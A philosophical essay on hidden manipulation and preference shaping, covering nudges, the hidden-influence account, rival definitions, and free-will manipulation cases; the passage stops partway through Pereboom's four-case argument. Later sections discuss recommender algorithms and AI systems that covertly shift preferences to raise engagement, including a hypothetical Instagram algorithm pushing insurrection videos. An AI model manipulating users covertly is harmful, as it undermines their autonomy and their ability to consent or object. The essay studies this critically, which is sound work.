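# Undetectable Manipulation: Philosophical Accounts and AI Systems That Shape Preferences

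## What manipulation is and what makes it undetectable

Manipulation is a way of influencing people without openly reasoning with them or forcing them, and it interferes with how they decide or how they come to want things. Philosophers dispute its exact definition. Much of it is easy to spot, as when a child nags their parents for ice cream. Some manipulation escapes the notice of the person it affects, and philosophers have imagined kinds that nobody in that person's world could discover. A person manipulated in these ways may acquire new tastes, be happy with them, and have no reason to ask where they came from.

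*The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens 2008) discusses school cafeterias that place healthy food first in line and at eye level, because students tend to pick what they see there. This is a nudge, a small change in how options are presented that makes one choice more likely and leaves the others open. Imagine a student, Anna, who eats at such a cafeteria for a year. She arrives fond of chips and cream cakes, doesn't want to change, and never thinks about the layout. By spring she takes salad out of habit, thinks of herself as someone who eats well, and buys salad at weekends too. If a friend asks, she says she likes salad and is glad she does.

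Bovens describes several ways repeated nudges can produce such a lasting taste. People may notice good qualities in the food that they had missed, their feelings may adapt to their habits, or they may change how they see themselves to match what they keep doing. He would count Anna's new preference as genuine because it fits the rest of what she now wants and persists outside the cafeteria. A student who went back to cake wherever the cakes came first would have made different choices without changing her tastes. Bovens does not think a preference is irrational merely because someone did not acquire it autonomously, but he is "slightly nervous" about cases like Anna's, where the nudge went against what the person originally wanted.

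### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

To get Anna to eat salad, the cafeteria manager could instead have put up a poster about heart disease or threatened to suspend anyone who bought a cake. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish persuasion from coercion using the example of a car dealer who wants her sales staff to work longer hours. She can argue that customers shop late in summer, so late shifts bring in more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both count as persuasion because she appeals to the staff openly and they can still say no. If she threatens their jobs, or in the extreme case puts a gun to their heads, she coerces them by removing every acceptable option but one. Even then, the staff understand what is happening and can explain afterwards why they stayed.

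According to Susser and colleagues, manipulation interferes with the decision-making process itself, so people no longer fully understand why they acted or whose ends they served. They write that a coerced person feels used, while a manipulated person feels played. Anna feels neither, since she would have to discover the manipulation to feel played.

The manager neither argued with her nor threatened her, but that alone does not show that he manipulated her. Someone who dresses up for a job interview also influences people without arguments or threats, and few people would call that manipulation. The manager could also say in his defence that something has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers this defence with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not entitle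 one of them to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, unplanned influence may be unavoidable, but using it deliberately still needs a justification. The encyclopedia reports no consensus, however, on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

Rearranging salads, if it is manipulation, belongs with flattery, guilt trips and misdirection in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls ordinary manipulation. Writers on free will usually mean something far more drastic, global manipulation, in which someone programs or reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, whether by direct engineering of the brain, supernatural intervention or radical indoctrination. Most people intuitively think the victim loses free will, and some philosophers use that intuition to argue that nobody is free if earlier causes fix every event. Few have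 asked whether ordinary manipulation takes away a little freedom in the same way.

Global manipulation changes more of a person than ordinary manipulation does, but it is not necessarily harder to detect. A prisoner may know that his captors are indoctrinating him, while Anna is unaware that even one of her tastes has been altered. Small influences can also add up, which is one reason for interest in recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user.

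### Preferences about preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person prefers one thing to another. For example, Anna preferred cake to salad in September but had the opposite preference in May. People also have second-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or act on. Anna would rather be someone who likes salad than someone who likes cake.

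In 1971, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt built an account of free will on the distinction between first-order and second-order desires. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, he defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire that a certain first-order desire actually move one to act.

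Frankfurt's example is drug addiction. The unwilling addict craves the drug, wants the craving not to move him, and takes the drug anyway. He can plausibly say that a force other than his own made him take it. The willing addict has the same craving and is delighted with it. Frankfurt holds that the willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. He still takes the drug freely, because he is acting on the desire he wants to act on.

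Anna resembles Frankfurt's willing addict, except that she has no compulsion. She likes salad and likes liking it. Frankfurt wrote that people who lack freedom of the will feel the lack either when their will conflicts with their second-order volitions, or when they realize that the two agree only by happy chance and not by their own doing. Hidden influence that fully succeeds prevents both experiences. Anna feels no conflict, and she does not suspect that anyone else helped bring about the agreement.

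Anna's case therefore raises a question about autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as governing oneself by desires and considerations that are one's own, not simply imposed from outside. Freedom generally concerns whether people can act on their desires, while autonomy concerns whether those desires are their own. Anna is free in the first sense because nothing stops her from eating what she wants.

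It is harder to say whether her desire is autonomous. Many philosophers have treated second-order approval as the mark of an autonomous desire, and Anna approves of hers. But an influence that gave her the taste may also have given her the approval. Asking whether she approves of her approval raises the same doubt, as does every further level of approval. Some philosophers reply by adding a condition about how the person came by the desire. Applying that condition would require Anna to know, or someone to find out, what happened in the cafeteria.

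### What may be hidden

People who call an influence hidden can mean different things. In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) note that a nudger can be open about the nudge's existence, its mechanism, its source or its goal. Anna could be unaware of any of these. She may not notice that anything is influencing her. She may sense that something about the counter affects her but not know that people favour whatever comes first. She may know this too but think the cook happened to lay the food out that way. Or she may know that the manager arranged it and believe that he cares about her health, when in fact a salad supplier pays him for the spot.

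De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, draw the distinctions a little differently. They separate facts about the surroundings (the healthy food is at eye level), facts about effects (its position may sway a choice) and facts about the nudger (someone put it there, knowing this, in order to sway people). The division helps because facts about the surroundings are often in plain sight. Anna saw the salad every day, but she may not have noticed that its position influenced her.

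Sometimes only the mechanism is hidden, and nobody has set out to hide it. Bovens recalls that people buying a new car readily add an expensive radio to the bill, though they would never pay as much for the same radio the next day. They can see the radio and its price, but they don't notice the pattern in their choices. Once someone points it out, they usually try to choose more consistently.

Uber's management of its drivers, as journalists and researchers described it in the 2010s, combined several kinds of concealment. A driver who tried to log off might read that he was $10 away from making $330. He could see the message and who sent it, but he was less likely to think about the psychology behind it, which Susser and colleagues identify as people's preoccupation with reaching goals, or about how Uber's interests differed from his own. Drivers benefit when a shortage of drivers raises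 fares, whereas Uber benefits from having many drivers on the road at competitive prices.

### Four degrees of undetectability

Susser and colleagues define hidden influence as influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. The second condition matters more, because people fail to notice many influences that a moment's attention would reveal, and those don't count as hidden. For example, if Anna had once looked along the counter and wondered why the cakes were at the far end, she would probably have guessed the reason.

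Other influence can be noticed, but only with knowledge or effort that few targets apply at the time. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A patient who hears the first figure can work out the second. But to notice the influence, she has to know that such wording sways people and then ask herself how she would have felt about the other version.

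Influence is undetectable to its target when neither reflection nor any evidence available to them would reveal it, even if other people might find it. The standard example is the subliminal image, which appears on a screen too briefly for anyone to see. A viewer who knows the technique and watches closely will still see nothing, but an engineer checking the recording frame by frame will find the image. The example illustrates a kind of concealment, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate what subliminal messages can do.

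In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about how advertisers could reach teenagers at moments when they felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook called the report misleading and said the tools it described were not for targeting advertisements. If an advertiser had used them that way, a teenager who saw the advertisement would have had no way to tell that it was timed to her mood.

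Influence is undetectable from inside when nobody in the affected world could discover it. Suppose people live in a perfect computer simulation, and its operator changes what they all like for breakfast and alters every memory, diary and shop record to match. No investigator in that world could discover the change, because the operator controls all the evidence.

The same technique can be easier for some people to detect than for others. De Marco and Douglas imagine Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped to make nudges famous, walking into the cafeteria. He could easily see what the manager was doing. Some facts about a technique can also be easier to detect than others. Anna could notice the layout at a glance and guess that someone intended it, but have no way to learn about the supplier's payment if the only record is in the manager's desk.

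### Bovens's test

In *Nudge* (2008), Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler approved of the rearranged cafeteria but objected to subliminal images. Bovens asks how the two differ. He imagines a government that splices pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme popular with people who eat badly. Thaler and Sunstein would reject this even if the government announced that it was using subliminal images, because viewers could not monitor something invisible. But a government can announce that it uses nudges just as easily, so an announcement cannot make one acceptable and the other not.

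Bovens distinguishes two kinds of openness. With type interference transparency, the government tells people that it uses a certain kind of influence. With token interference transparency, people can recognise each instance when they meet it. He requires the second kind, but only in principle. The cafeteria's layout meets this requirement without a billboard explaining it, because a watchful person could identify the intention behind it and protest if she thought the government had exceeded its mandate. Subliminal images fail even if the government announces them, because a public that allowed them could not check how they were used. Viewers who had agreed to images promoting carrots, for example, could not tell whether the government was also inserting advertisements for itself before an election. Experts with the right equipment could tell, but Bovens thinks it important that ordinary people,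 especially those who object to nudging, can detect the influence themselves.

The test is stricter than it looks because it covers intentions. If the supplier is paying the manager, a watchful Anna will notice the layout but wrongly conclude that the manager wants her to be healthy. In another respect, the test seems too lenient. De Marco and Douglas observe that Bovens never explains what watchfulness is, beyond suggesting that ordinary people can choose it. A test that looks at instances one at a time can miss their cumulative effect. Anna might notice the layout at every lunch and still not notice that a year of lunches was changing what she likes.

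One reason not to require full disclosure is Bovens's worry that nudges "work best in the dark", so that disclosure would weaken them. Bruns and colleagues pooled 117 results from 23 publications that compared nudges with and without an explanatory message. On average, the message strengthened the nudge's effect on people's choices. However, some 88% of the results concerned defaults, the options that apply unless a person opts out, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. When the researchers kept only studies that included a group without any nudge, they found no significant effect of disclosure either way. Bovens's worry looks mistaken for defaults, but the experiments recorded choices, perceptions and intentions, which provide little evidence about a taste that forms over a year.

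### Questions that the degrees raise

The claim that influence gets worse as it gets harder to detect needs an argument. Hiding an influence may not be what makes it manipulative, since nagging and emotional blackmail are often done openly. It is also not obvious that undetected influence takes away more freedom. De Marco and Douglas argue that a nudge can be easy to resist even for someone who could not easily become aware of it. For example, a student who is determined to have cake may well walk past the salad without wondering who put it there.

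It is harder to say whether the manager harmed Anna. She is content and probably healthier, and if she never learns what happened, nothing may ever seem wrong to her. Anyone who thinks the manager harmed her has to say what she lost. Whether or not she was harmed, people can object to the influence only if somebody can discover it. Anna could discover the influence of the counter's layout, and an engineer could do the same for the carrot-eaters, but in the simulated world only the operator knows that anyone's breakfast has changed.

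## Whether influence must be hidden to count as manipulation

Anna never found out why she started eating salad, and on one influential view her ignorance would make the manager's influence manipulative. The political theorist Alan Ware held in 1981 that a manipulated person does not know, or does not understand, how someone else is affecting her choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Strudler (2005) thought it enough for manipulation that someone changes a person's behaviour through a chain of events that succeeds only because the person is unaware of it. Anna might meet Ware's condition but not Strudler's, since she might have started eating salad even with a notice over the counter. The experiments in which an announcement failed to weaken defaults suggest that some nudges work on people who know about them.

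### The hidden-influence account

Susser and colleagues turned the idea into a definition of manipulation as hidden influence. Their definition requires that targets could not easily become aware of the influence, and a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds the qualification "were they to try and understand what was impacting their decision-making process". The test is therefore whether targets who made an honest effort to understand the influence would easily succeed.

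Cass Sunstein objected that it is too hard to say what has to be in the open. When a government puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues reply that people can rely on assumptions that usually hold. A smoker who sees a diseased lung on the packet can guess that a health agency wants her to stop and is trying to frighten or disgust her. Suppose she later learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that people would drink instead of smoke. The influence would have been hidden even though the picture was visible, because it exploited an assumption she was entitled to make. By the same reasoning, the salad supplier's secret payment would make the cafeteria's layout a hidden influence, although Anna can see every dish.

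Susser and colleagues think awareness matters because it determines who makes the decision. A person who knows that someone is trying to influence her can take that into account. She can ask what the other person stands to gain, resist, or go along with it anyway, and the decision is still hers. If she does not know, someone else's reasons shape her choice without her examining them. In this sense the manipulator takes over her decision, though Susser and colleagues add that he rarely does so completely.

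Susser and colleagues illustrate the point with Tom, who loves martinis but ought not to drink, and two groups of his friends. One group puts the finest martinis in front of him, and he gives in. He decided badly, but they did not manipulate him, because he knew what they were doing. The other group knows that he worries about his weight. They share articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he stays sober without suspecting a plan. Susser and colleagues hold that these friends did manipulate him, even though he decided well by his own standards.

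On this account, hidden influence counts as manipulation only if the hiding is intentional and the attempt succeeds. The hiding must be intentional because much of what shapes anyone's experience lies outside their awareness for no sinister reason. A target who sees through the attempt has not been manipulated, just as a listener who disbelieves a lie has not been deceived.

### Manipulation in plain view

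Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure fit badly with the view that manipulation must be hidden. When a teenager nags a parent for a new phone, the parent knows what the teenager wants and how he is trying to get it. The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes Janice, who has booked a holiday in New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice feels terrible and cancels. Mike does this openly, but most people would still say that he manipulated his daughter.

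Susser and colleagues deny that open pressure can be manipulation. They say that a target who cannot resist the pressure has been coerced, and that one who can resist but doesn't has simply acted on bad reasons. But many familiar cases fall between the two. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden, Beauchamp and King, 1986) describes a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best for him, but he takes it because refusing would be awkward and difficult. The doctor hasn't coerced him, since he had an acceptable alternative, but saying only that he acted on a bad reason leaves out the pressure the doctor put on him.

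Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, collects further cases in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, including one about a preference. Zaire works in online marketing and doesn't plan to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money, and she tries hard to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. If the advertisers manipulated Zaire, manipulation can shift a preference even in someone who understands it about as well as anyone could.

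A defender of the hidden-influence account might answer that Zaire cannot feel the advertisements working on her emotions, so something is still hidden. Klenk therefore adds a wartime example from Krstić and Saville (2019) that rules out this answer. Japanese propagandists promise good treatment to Black American soldiers who defect, knowing that those soldiers will not believe it. They count on white soldiers to wonder what their Black comrades believe. Nobody believes the promise, but trust breaks down and the army withdraws the Black units.

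Klenk also objects to the condition that the attempt must succeed. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride by asking him to imagine what his colleagues will think. If the buyer spots the trick, the hidden-influence account implies that no manipulation took place. Klenk finds it odd that whether the salesman's act counts as manipulation should depend on how alert or lucky the buyer was. He also worries that, on this account, targets would seem to have a duty to catch manipulators, and governments would find it easier to educate the public than to restrain salesmen.

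Susser and colleagues can account for most of this. They use a separate term, "manipulative practices", for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, so a regulator could act against the salesman whether or not his tactic worked on this buyer. Mike's guilt trip is a more serious problem for their account because it succeeds without being hidden.

Influence can also go unnoticed without being manipulative. Klenk gives the example of a nurse assisting at an operation whose patient pays no attention to what she is doing. She isn't trying to hide anything, and nobody would accuse her of manipulation. The example is consistent with the account of Susser and colleagues, which requires the hiding to be deliberate.

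Deliberate hiding can be innocent too. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk discusses a chess player who feints on one side of the board to attack on the other. Klenk thinks the player has fooled his opponent without manipulating him, because the player kept to the rules. Susser and colleagues could agree, since chess players expect feints.

### Hidden intentions

Perhaps manipulation can be open as long as its purpose is hidden. Radim Belohrad (2019) holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield (2020) holds that they use methods that obscure their intentions and let them deny having them. This makes some sense, because a person who knows that someone is influencing her but misreads the motive may see no need to be on guard. Othello listens to Iago because he takes him for a friend. The proposal also explains why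 the supplier's payment matters so much in the cafeteria example.

The view that manipulation must be hidden has trouble with open cases. When adolescents press a friend to smoke, he knows what they want him to do. Whitfield replies that a manipulator needs only plausible deniability. In another example, where Mike gets Janice to cancel a trip, he could indeed claim that he was just telling her how he felt. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging does not seem to need deniability, either to work or to count as manipulation. Klenk suggests that Mike could even admit his motives to Janice and she would probably still cancel.

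People also hide their intentions in cases where it is doubtful that they manipulate anyone. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment and wins office, but doesn't care about the environment herself. Klenk thinks she manipulates the voters, but it seems at least as natural to say that she misleads them about herself and gives them sound reasons for a policy.

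### Accounts that do without hiddenness

If Mike and Iago are both manipulators, either they share something other than concealment or the word "manipulation" covers several different things. Suppose a cigarette advertisement pairs a brand with a rugged, healthy cowboy, and a viewer comes to want cigarettes without noticing why. Philosophers with quite different theories can agree that the advertiser manipulated the viewer but disagree about what he did wrong.

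Robert Noggle (1996) argues that manipulators try to trick people into a faulty state of mind, meaning one that falls short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things the person has reason to want, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is relevant. Noggle judges manipulation by the manipulator's own view of these ideals, much as lying depends on what the liar believes to be true. On this account, a concealed preference change is manipulative if the person behind it thinks the target has no good reason to hold the new preference. Barnhill (2014) adds that the fault must typically be against the target's interests.

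The trickery account has trouble explaining manipulation by pressure. Klenk gives the example of Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola to eat her lunch or he will hurt himself. He is plainly manipulating her, but he need not be trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, because if he means it, she has good reason to be alarmed.

In 2025 Noggle widened his account to cover such cases. He now argues that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can be either a faulty state of mind, as before, or an akratic choice, one that a person makes against her own better judgement. On this view, secretly installing a preference is manipulative if the target made some mistake in coming to hold it, and pressure works by getting people to choose akratically. But pressure may not always work this way, and the philosopher Shlomo Cohen questions whether it does. A parent who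 buys the phone to get some peace may have judged correctly that peace was worth the money.

According to Massimo Renzo (2025), a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, aiming to make her either fail to do what she has reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Renzo thinks manipulators exploit their targets' powers of reasoning rather than bypass them, as Iago does when he plants a handkerchief and leaves Othello to draw the conclusion. A concealed preference change can therefore be manipulative even when the new preference is sensible, if the manipulator has arranged for the target to hold it on bad grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a gap in accounts of this kind, which are hard to test until someone says whether the relevant reasons are moral or prudential and whether they depend on the facts or on what the person believes.

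Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and doesn't care whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. He compares this to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. To identify this carelessness, Klenk proposes asking whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it revealed no such reasons. For example, the meditation app Headspace sends its users reminders to be mindful. By this test, the reminders are manipulative if the designers would have kept them even if they revealed no reasons for being mindful, because the designers wanted people to use the app more.

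Klenk's account covers Mike, Mark and the cigarette advertiser, because none of them cares whether his method reveals reasons. It also counts a great deal else as manipulation, including many sales pitches and much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this because he does not treat the word as a criticism. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he says that an influencer avoids manipulation only if his method reveals reasons and he would have dropped it if it had not. Read literally, this has the odder result that a conscientious teacher whose explanation only confuses the class is a manipulator.

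Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster concept, whose instances resemble clear examples to varying degrees, rather than looking for a condition they all share. A metaphor connects these instances: operating a person like a mechanism. An influence fits the metaphor better the more of these features it has: the influencer intends to operate the person this way, gets into her head, and exploits her psychological weaknesses, and the influence lacks transparency, has effects she does not want, and departs from what people expect in the situation. None of these features is required. Hiding a preference change makes it more manipulative, but an open one can still count as manipulation because of other features. Cohen's account fits the variety of cases better than its rivals do, but it gives no clear answer about borderline cases.

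### When the new preference is good for the target

Anna's is one of those cases. Assume that nobody paid the manager, that he wanted the students to be healthier, that salad is good for Anna, and that she is pleased with her new taste.

On Noggle's 1996 account, the manager did not manipulate Anna. He thinks she has reason to want salad, so he was moving her desires towards the ideal and not away from it. Barnhill's condition also suggests that he did not manipulate her, since the change is in her interest. Susser and colleagues would probably agree, but because nothing was hidden. They regard most of the nudges that Thaler and Sunstein recommend as transparent, and Anna could have worked out why the salad was at the front.

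Klenk reaches the opposite verdict about a nearly identical cafeteria. The manager in his example chooses the layout because it sells healthy food, and would have chosen it whether or not it showed the students any reason to eat well. Klenk uses the case against the trickery account, because the manager wants the students to eat salad and does not want them to choose badly or for poor reasons. Their poor reasons are a side effect that he doesn't mind.

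The same observation raises a problem for Renzo's definition. In her first weeks Anna ate the right food for the wrong reason, which he counts as falling short. But his definition requires the manipulator to interfere in order to make her fall short, and the manager had no such aim. Renzo does believe that someone can manipulate a person for her own good. In his view, someone who steers a person towards her own goals still imposes on her the end of reaching them, and does not leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue them. Whether this describes the manager depends on whether he meant to get around Anna's judgement or never thought about it.

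On Noggle's 2025 account, whether Anna was manipulated depends on whether she made a mistake. In October she may have taken the salad because it was nearest, which is a poor reason to choose a lunch. By May she took it because she liked it, and that isn't a mistake. The early lunches might therefore count as manipulation even though there is nothing wrong with the taste they produced. On Cohen's account, the manager manipulated Anna only slightly. He exploited a habit of taking whatever comes first, but a cafeteria has to put some food first. Anna didn't want to change in September but was glad of the change in May, so whether the effect was unwanted depends on when we ask her.

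Some of these verdicts reverse if the target is Tom. Suppose his friends post accurate articles for a year, until he loses his taste for martinis. Susser and colleagues would call this manipulation throughout. Noggle and Renzo would have little to object to, because the articles are true and relevant and Tom changed his mind for good reasons. Klenk's verdict would depend on whether the friends would have switched to something uninformative if it had worked better. Two people who disagree about whether a benevolent influence is manipulative may be disagreeing about whether it is worse to be influenced openly but without reasons, as Anna was by the counter, or with good reasons from a hidden source, as Tom was.

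### Manipulation without a manipulator

Every verdict about the cafeteria depends on the manager's beliefs, aims or attitude, so it is harder to judge software that has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a program that tries out different content, notifications and screen designs and keeps whatever gets people to buy more or stay longer. It could end up with the same tricks a manipulative person would have chosen. Susser and colleagues would look for a person who intended to hide the influence. They argue that people know hidden causes shape their experience but do not expect someone to be meddling with it, as happens to the man in the film *The Truman Show*, who does not know that his whole life is a television programme.

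Human manipulation may not need much intention either. Marcia Baron (2014) thinks it is enough for someone to want to get his way and be reckless about how he does it. Kate Manne (2014) describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Her presents tend to make them feel guilty, but she does not consciously intend this.

Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) goes further and removes intention altogether. It imagines an Instagram engineer who writes an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that people will find interesting, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After training, the algorithm shows American users of every political persuasion videos urging insurrection and advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise and others are horrified, but both groups keep watching. The engineer did not expect this, so it would be wrong to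 say that he was manipulating them.

The definition would be too broad if we repaired it by counting as manipulation any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making, whoever or whatever exerts it. Suppose Daniel, three months sober, is having dinner with friends when he sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he is overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger's face affected him without engaging his reason, but the stranger did not manipulate him.

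The Cardiff argument comes from a chapter by Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). It adds the condition that an influence that gets around rational decision-making is manipulative only if its tendency to do so partly explains why it is there. The algorithm shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen, whereas the effect of the stranger's face on Daniel does not explain why the face is there. A cafeteria manager who shuffled the dishes every week and kept whichever order sold the most salad could also meet this condition, without ever wondering why that order worked. The condition does not require the influence to be hidden, but the process it describes can easily produce influence that nobody has noticed, including the manager.

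Klenk's carelessness account defines what it is to act manipulatively, but he argues that a person's behaviour can be manipulated even if nobody acted that way. In his view, behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. If a robot replaced Iago, he says, whatever is wrong with Othello's beliefs would stay the same. The phrase "in the right way" excludes accidents of history. In an example Klenk borrows from David Enoch, kidnappers lock a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano, and she takes up playing and comes to love it. An injustice led to her passion, but Klenk does not count it as manipulated because she could have acquired the same passion in similar circumstances without the injustice.

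This account suits preferences that people hold contentedly. Klenk applies it to Vasanti, an Indian woman described by Martha Nussbaum, who after years in an abusive marriage regarded the abuse as a normal part of a woman's life. But the account needs a theory of what people are entitled to, and it stretches the word "manipulation". Klenk concludes that low underpasses manipulate the citizens they keep away from a public beach, though it would be more usual to say that the underpasses exclude them. He also allows the injustice to be trivial and says that we will find some injustice wherever we are prepared to speak of manipulation, so it is hard to imagine a counterexample.

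In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues do not settle on a definition. They separate four features that a definition might use and ask how anyone could measure each in a machine:

- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. An incentive does not prove manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on it.
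- **Intent.** A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. The paper makes no claim that such a system has a mind. One possible test is whether the system changes its behaviour, when its circumstances change, in a way that preserves its influence.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Asking them is unreliable, because a question about whether a system changed them may prompt them to say yes, and even its designers may not know what it is doing.
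- **Harm.** A system harms people if they would have been better off without its action. But people change anyway, so one has to decide what they would have been like without it, and which changes are for the worse.

The Cardiff condition is stricter than requiring an incentive but weaker than requiring intent. The effect on people must help to explain what the system does, but trial and error can bring this about without any planning. This is a sensible standard for software that learns from clicks, and investigators could look for evidence that a system meets it by changing what the training rewards and seeing whether the behaviour goes away.

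Carroll and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that a person who knows about an influence has been open to persuasion if they accept it and is facing coercion if they do not. This is very close to the dilemma that Susser and colleagues posed about guilt trips. Zaire is a counterexample to both, because she knew about the advertisements and did not accept them, but nobody coerced her.

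### What hiding adds

Even if manipulation can be open, hiding it limits what the target can do. Carroll and colleagues point out that people cannot consent to an influence they are unaware of and may fail to resist it. Awareness does not guarantee resistance, since Zaire's knowledge did not protect her. But it does give her other ways to resist, such as blocking the advertisements or talking to a friend about her doubts, which Anna has no reason to do.

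Hiding manipulation also prevents people from complaining about it. Janice can tell her father to stop, refuse to discuss her holidays with him, or stay angry for a month. Jongepier and Klenk observe that Othello has Emilia, who eventually exposes Iago, and that people online rarely have anyone like her. People often cannot tell that they have been manipulated, let alone who is responsible, and when they do suspect it, they tend to feel more confused or weary than angry.

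Hiding an influence can also help it change what people want, whereas open pressure often gets them to comply without changing their preferences. The parent who buys the phone still thinks it a waste of money, and Janice may still long to see New York. Someone who acquires a taste without noticing the influence behind it has no such objection. She treats the taste as her own, builds habits around it, and defends it if anyone questions it. Open influence can also change someone's mind, as Zaire's case shows, but she at least has a reason to distrust her new doubts.

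None of this requires defining manipulation as hidden. Barnhill suggested in 2022 that it is often more useful to identify the feature that led someone to call an influence manipulative, and then ask whether that feature is objectionable. Sunstein similarly thinks an approximate definition is enough for the legal right against manipulation that he proposes.

Whether hidden influence also takes away a person's autonomy is a separate question. Susser and colleagues believe that loss of autonomy is the deepest harm manipulation does. In *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), Klenk and Jeff Hancock reply that a person can be fully autonomous while being manipulated, so anyone who says a technology has reduced people's autonomy needs evidence beyond the fact that it manipulated them. In Anna's case, the evidence would have to show that she has become less able to run her own life, not merely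 that she is wrong about where her taste for salad came from.

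## Freedom and responsibility when values are secretly installed

The question of blame matters more when a secretly altered value leads someone to do harm than when it leads Anna to eat salad. Such a person does what she wants, approves of wanting it, and doesn't know that somebody else arranged this. Philosophers have discussed such people for decades, mostly through imagined cases of global manipulation and mostly to settle an older dispute about free will. In doing so, they have had to decide what a person loses when someone else chooses her values.

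In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr describe a deterministic universe as one in which the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists think people can be free and responsible in such a universe, and incompatibilists think they cannot. Some incompatibilists conclude that nobody is free. Others, called libertarians, believe that people do act freely and that determinism is therefore false.

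Compatibilists have to explain what freedom is if it doesn't require a gap in the chain of causes. They usually look at how a person's mind works when she acts. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, lists four well-known proposals about what is enough for freedom:

- Nothing constrains the person, and the action flows from her character (David Hume and A. J. Ayer).
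- She acts on a desire that she wants to act on (Harry Frankfurt).
- The process that produces her action responds to reasons well enough (John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza).
- She can understand moral reasons and control her behaviour in the light of them (R. Jay Wallace).

A person can respond to reasons "well enough" without responding to every good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* gives the example of Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz. She wouldn't stop for $100, but she would for $1,000 or more. That pattern is sane, even if she would have kept waltzing after hearing that her mother was hurt. Something would be wrong with her if she would stop for $1,000 but not for $1,001.

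### Control without constraint

Robert Kane, an American philosopher who defended libertarian free will, argued that a person could meet conditions like these and still be under someone else's control. The control people usually notice works by constraint, as when a jailer stops someone from doing what she wants or a blackmailer threatens to harm her if she does it. Kane contrasted this with covert nonconstraining control, in which the controller secretly arranges for people to want, intend and do only what he has planned, so they never run into an obstacle.

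Kane's main example was *Walden Two* (1948), a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a community whose planners shape its members' behaviour from childhood. The members do as they please, and nobody has to threaten them, because their upbringing taught them to want only what the community can provide. Skinner meant this as a picture of a good society, but Kane thought its members lacked free will because other people had chosen their purposes.

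Having the second-order desires that Frankfurt's theory requires does not protect a person against such control. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, imagines neuroscientists who make Jones want to rob a shop. They know Frankfurt's theory, so they also make Jones want to have this desire. Frankfurt would have to say that Jones robs the shop freely.

### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom built his four-case argument from stories of this kind. Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons, and in every version he meets all four compatibilist conditions. Only the source of his selfishness changes:

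1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts thinking about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. They know that he will then decide to kill White, and he would not have done so without the button.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. They do not intervene again, and his selfish reasoning eventually leads him to kill White.
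3. Plum's family and community trained him so rigorously that he came to reason in the same way, with the same result.
4. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world, and his selfish reasoning leads him to kill White.

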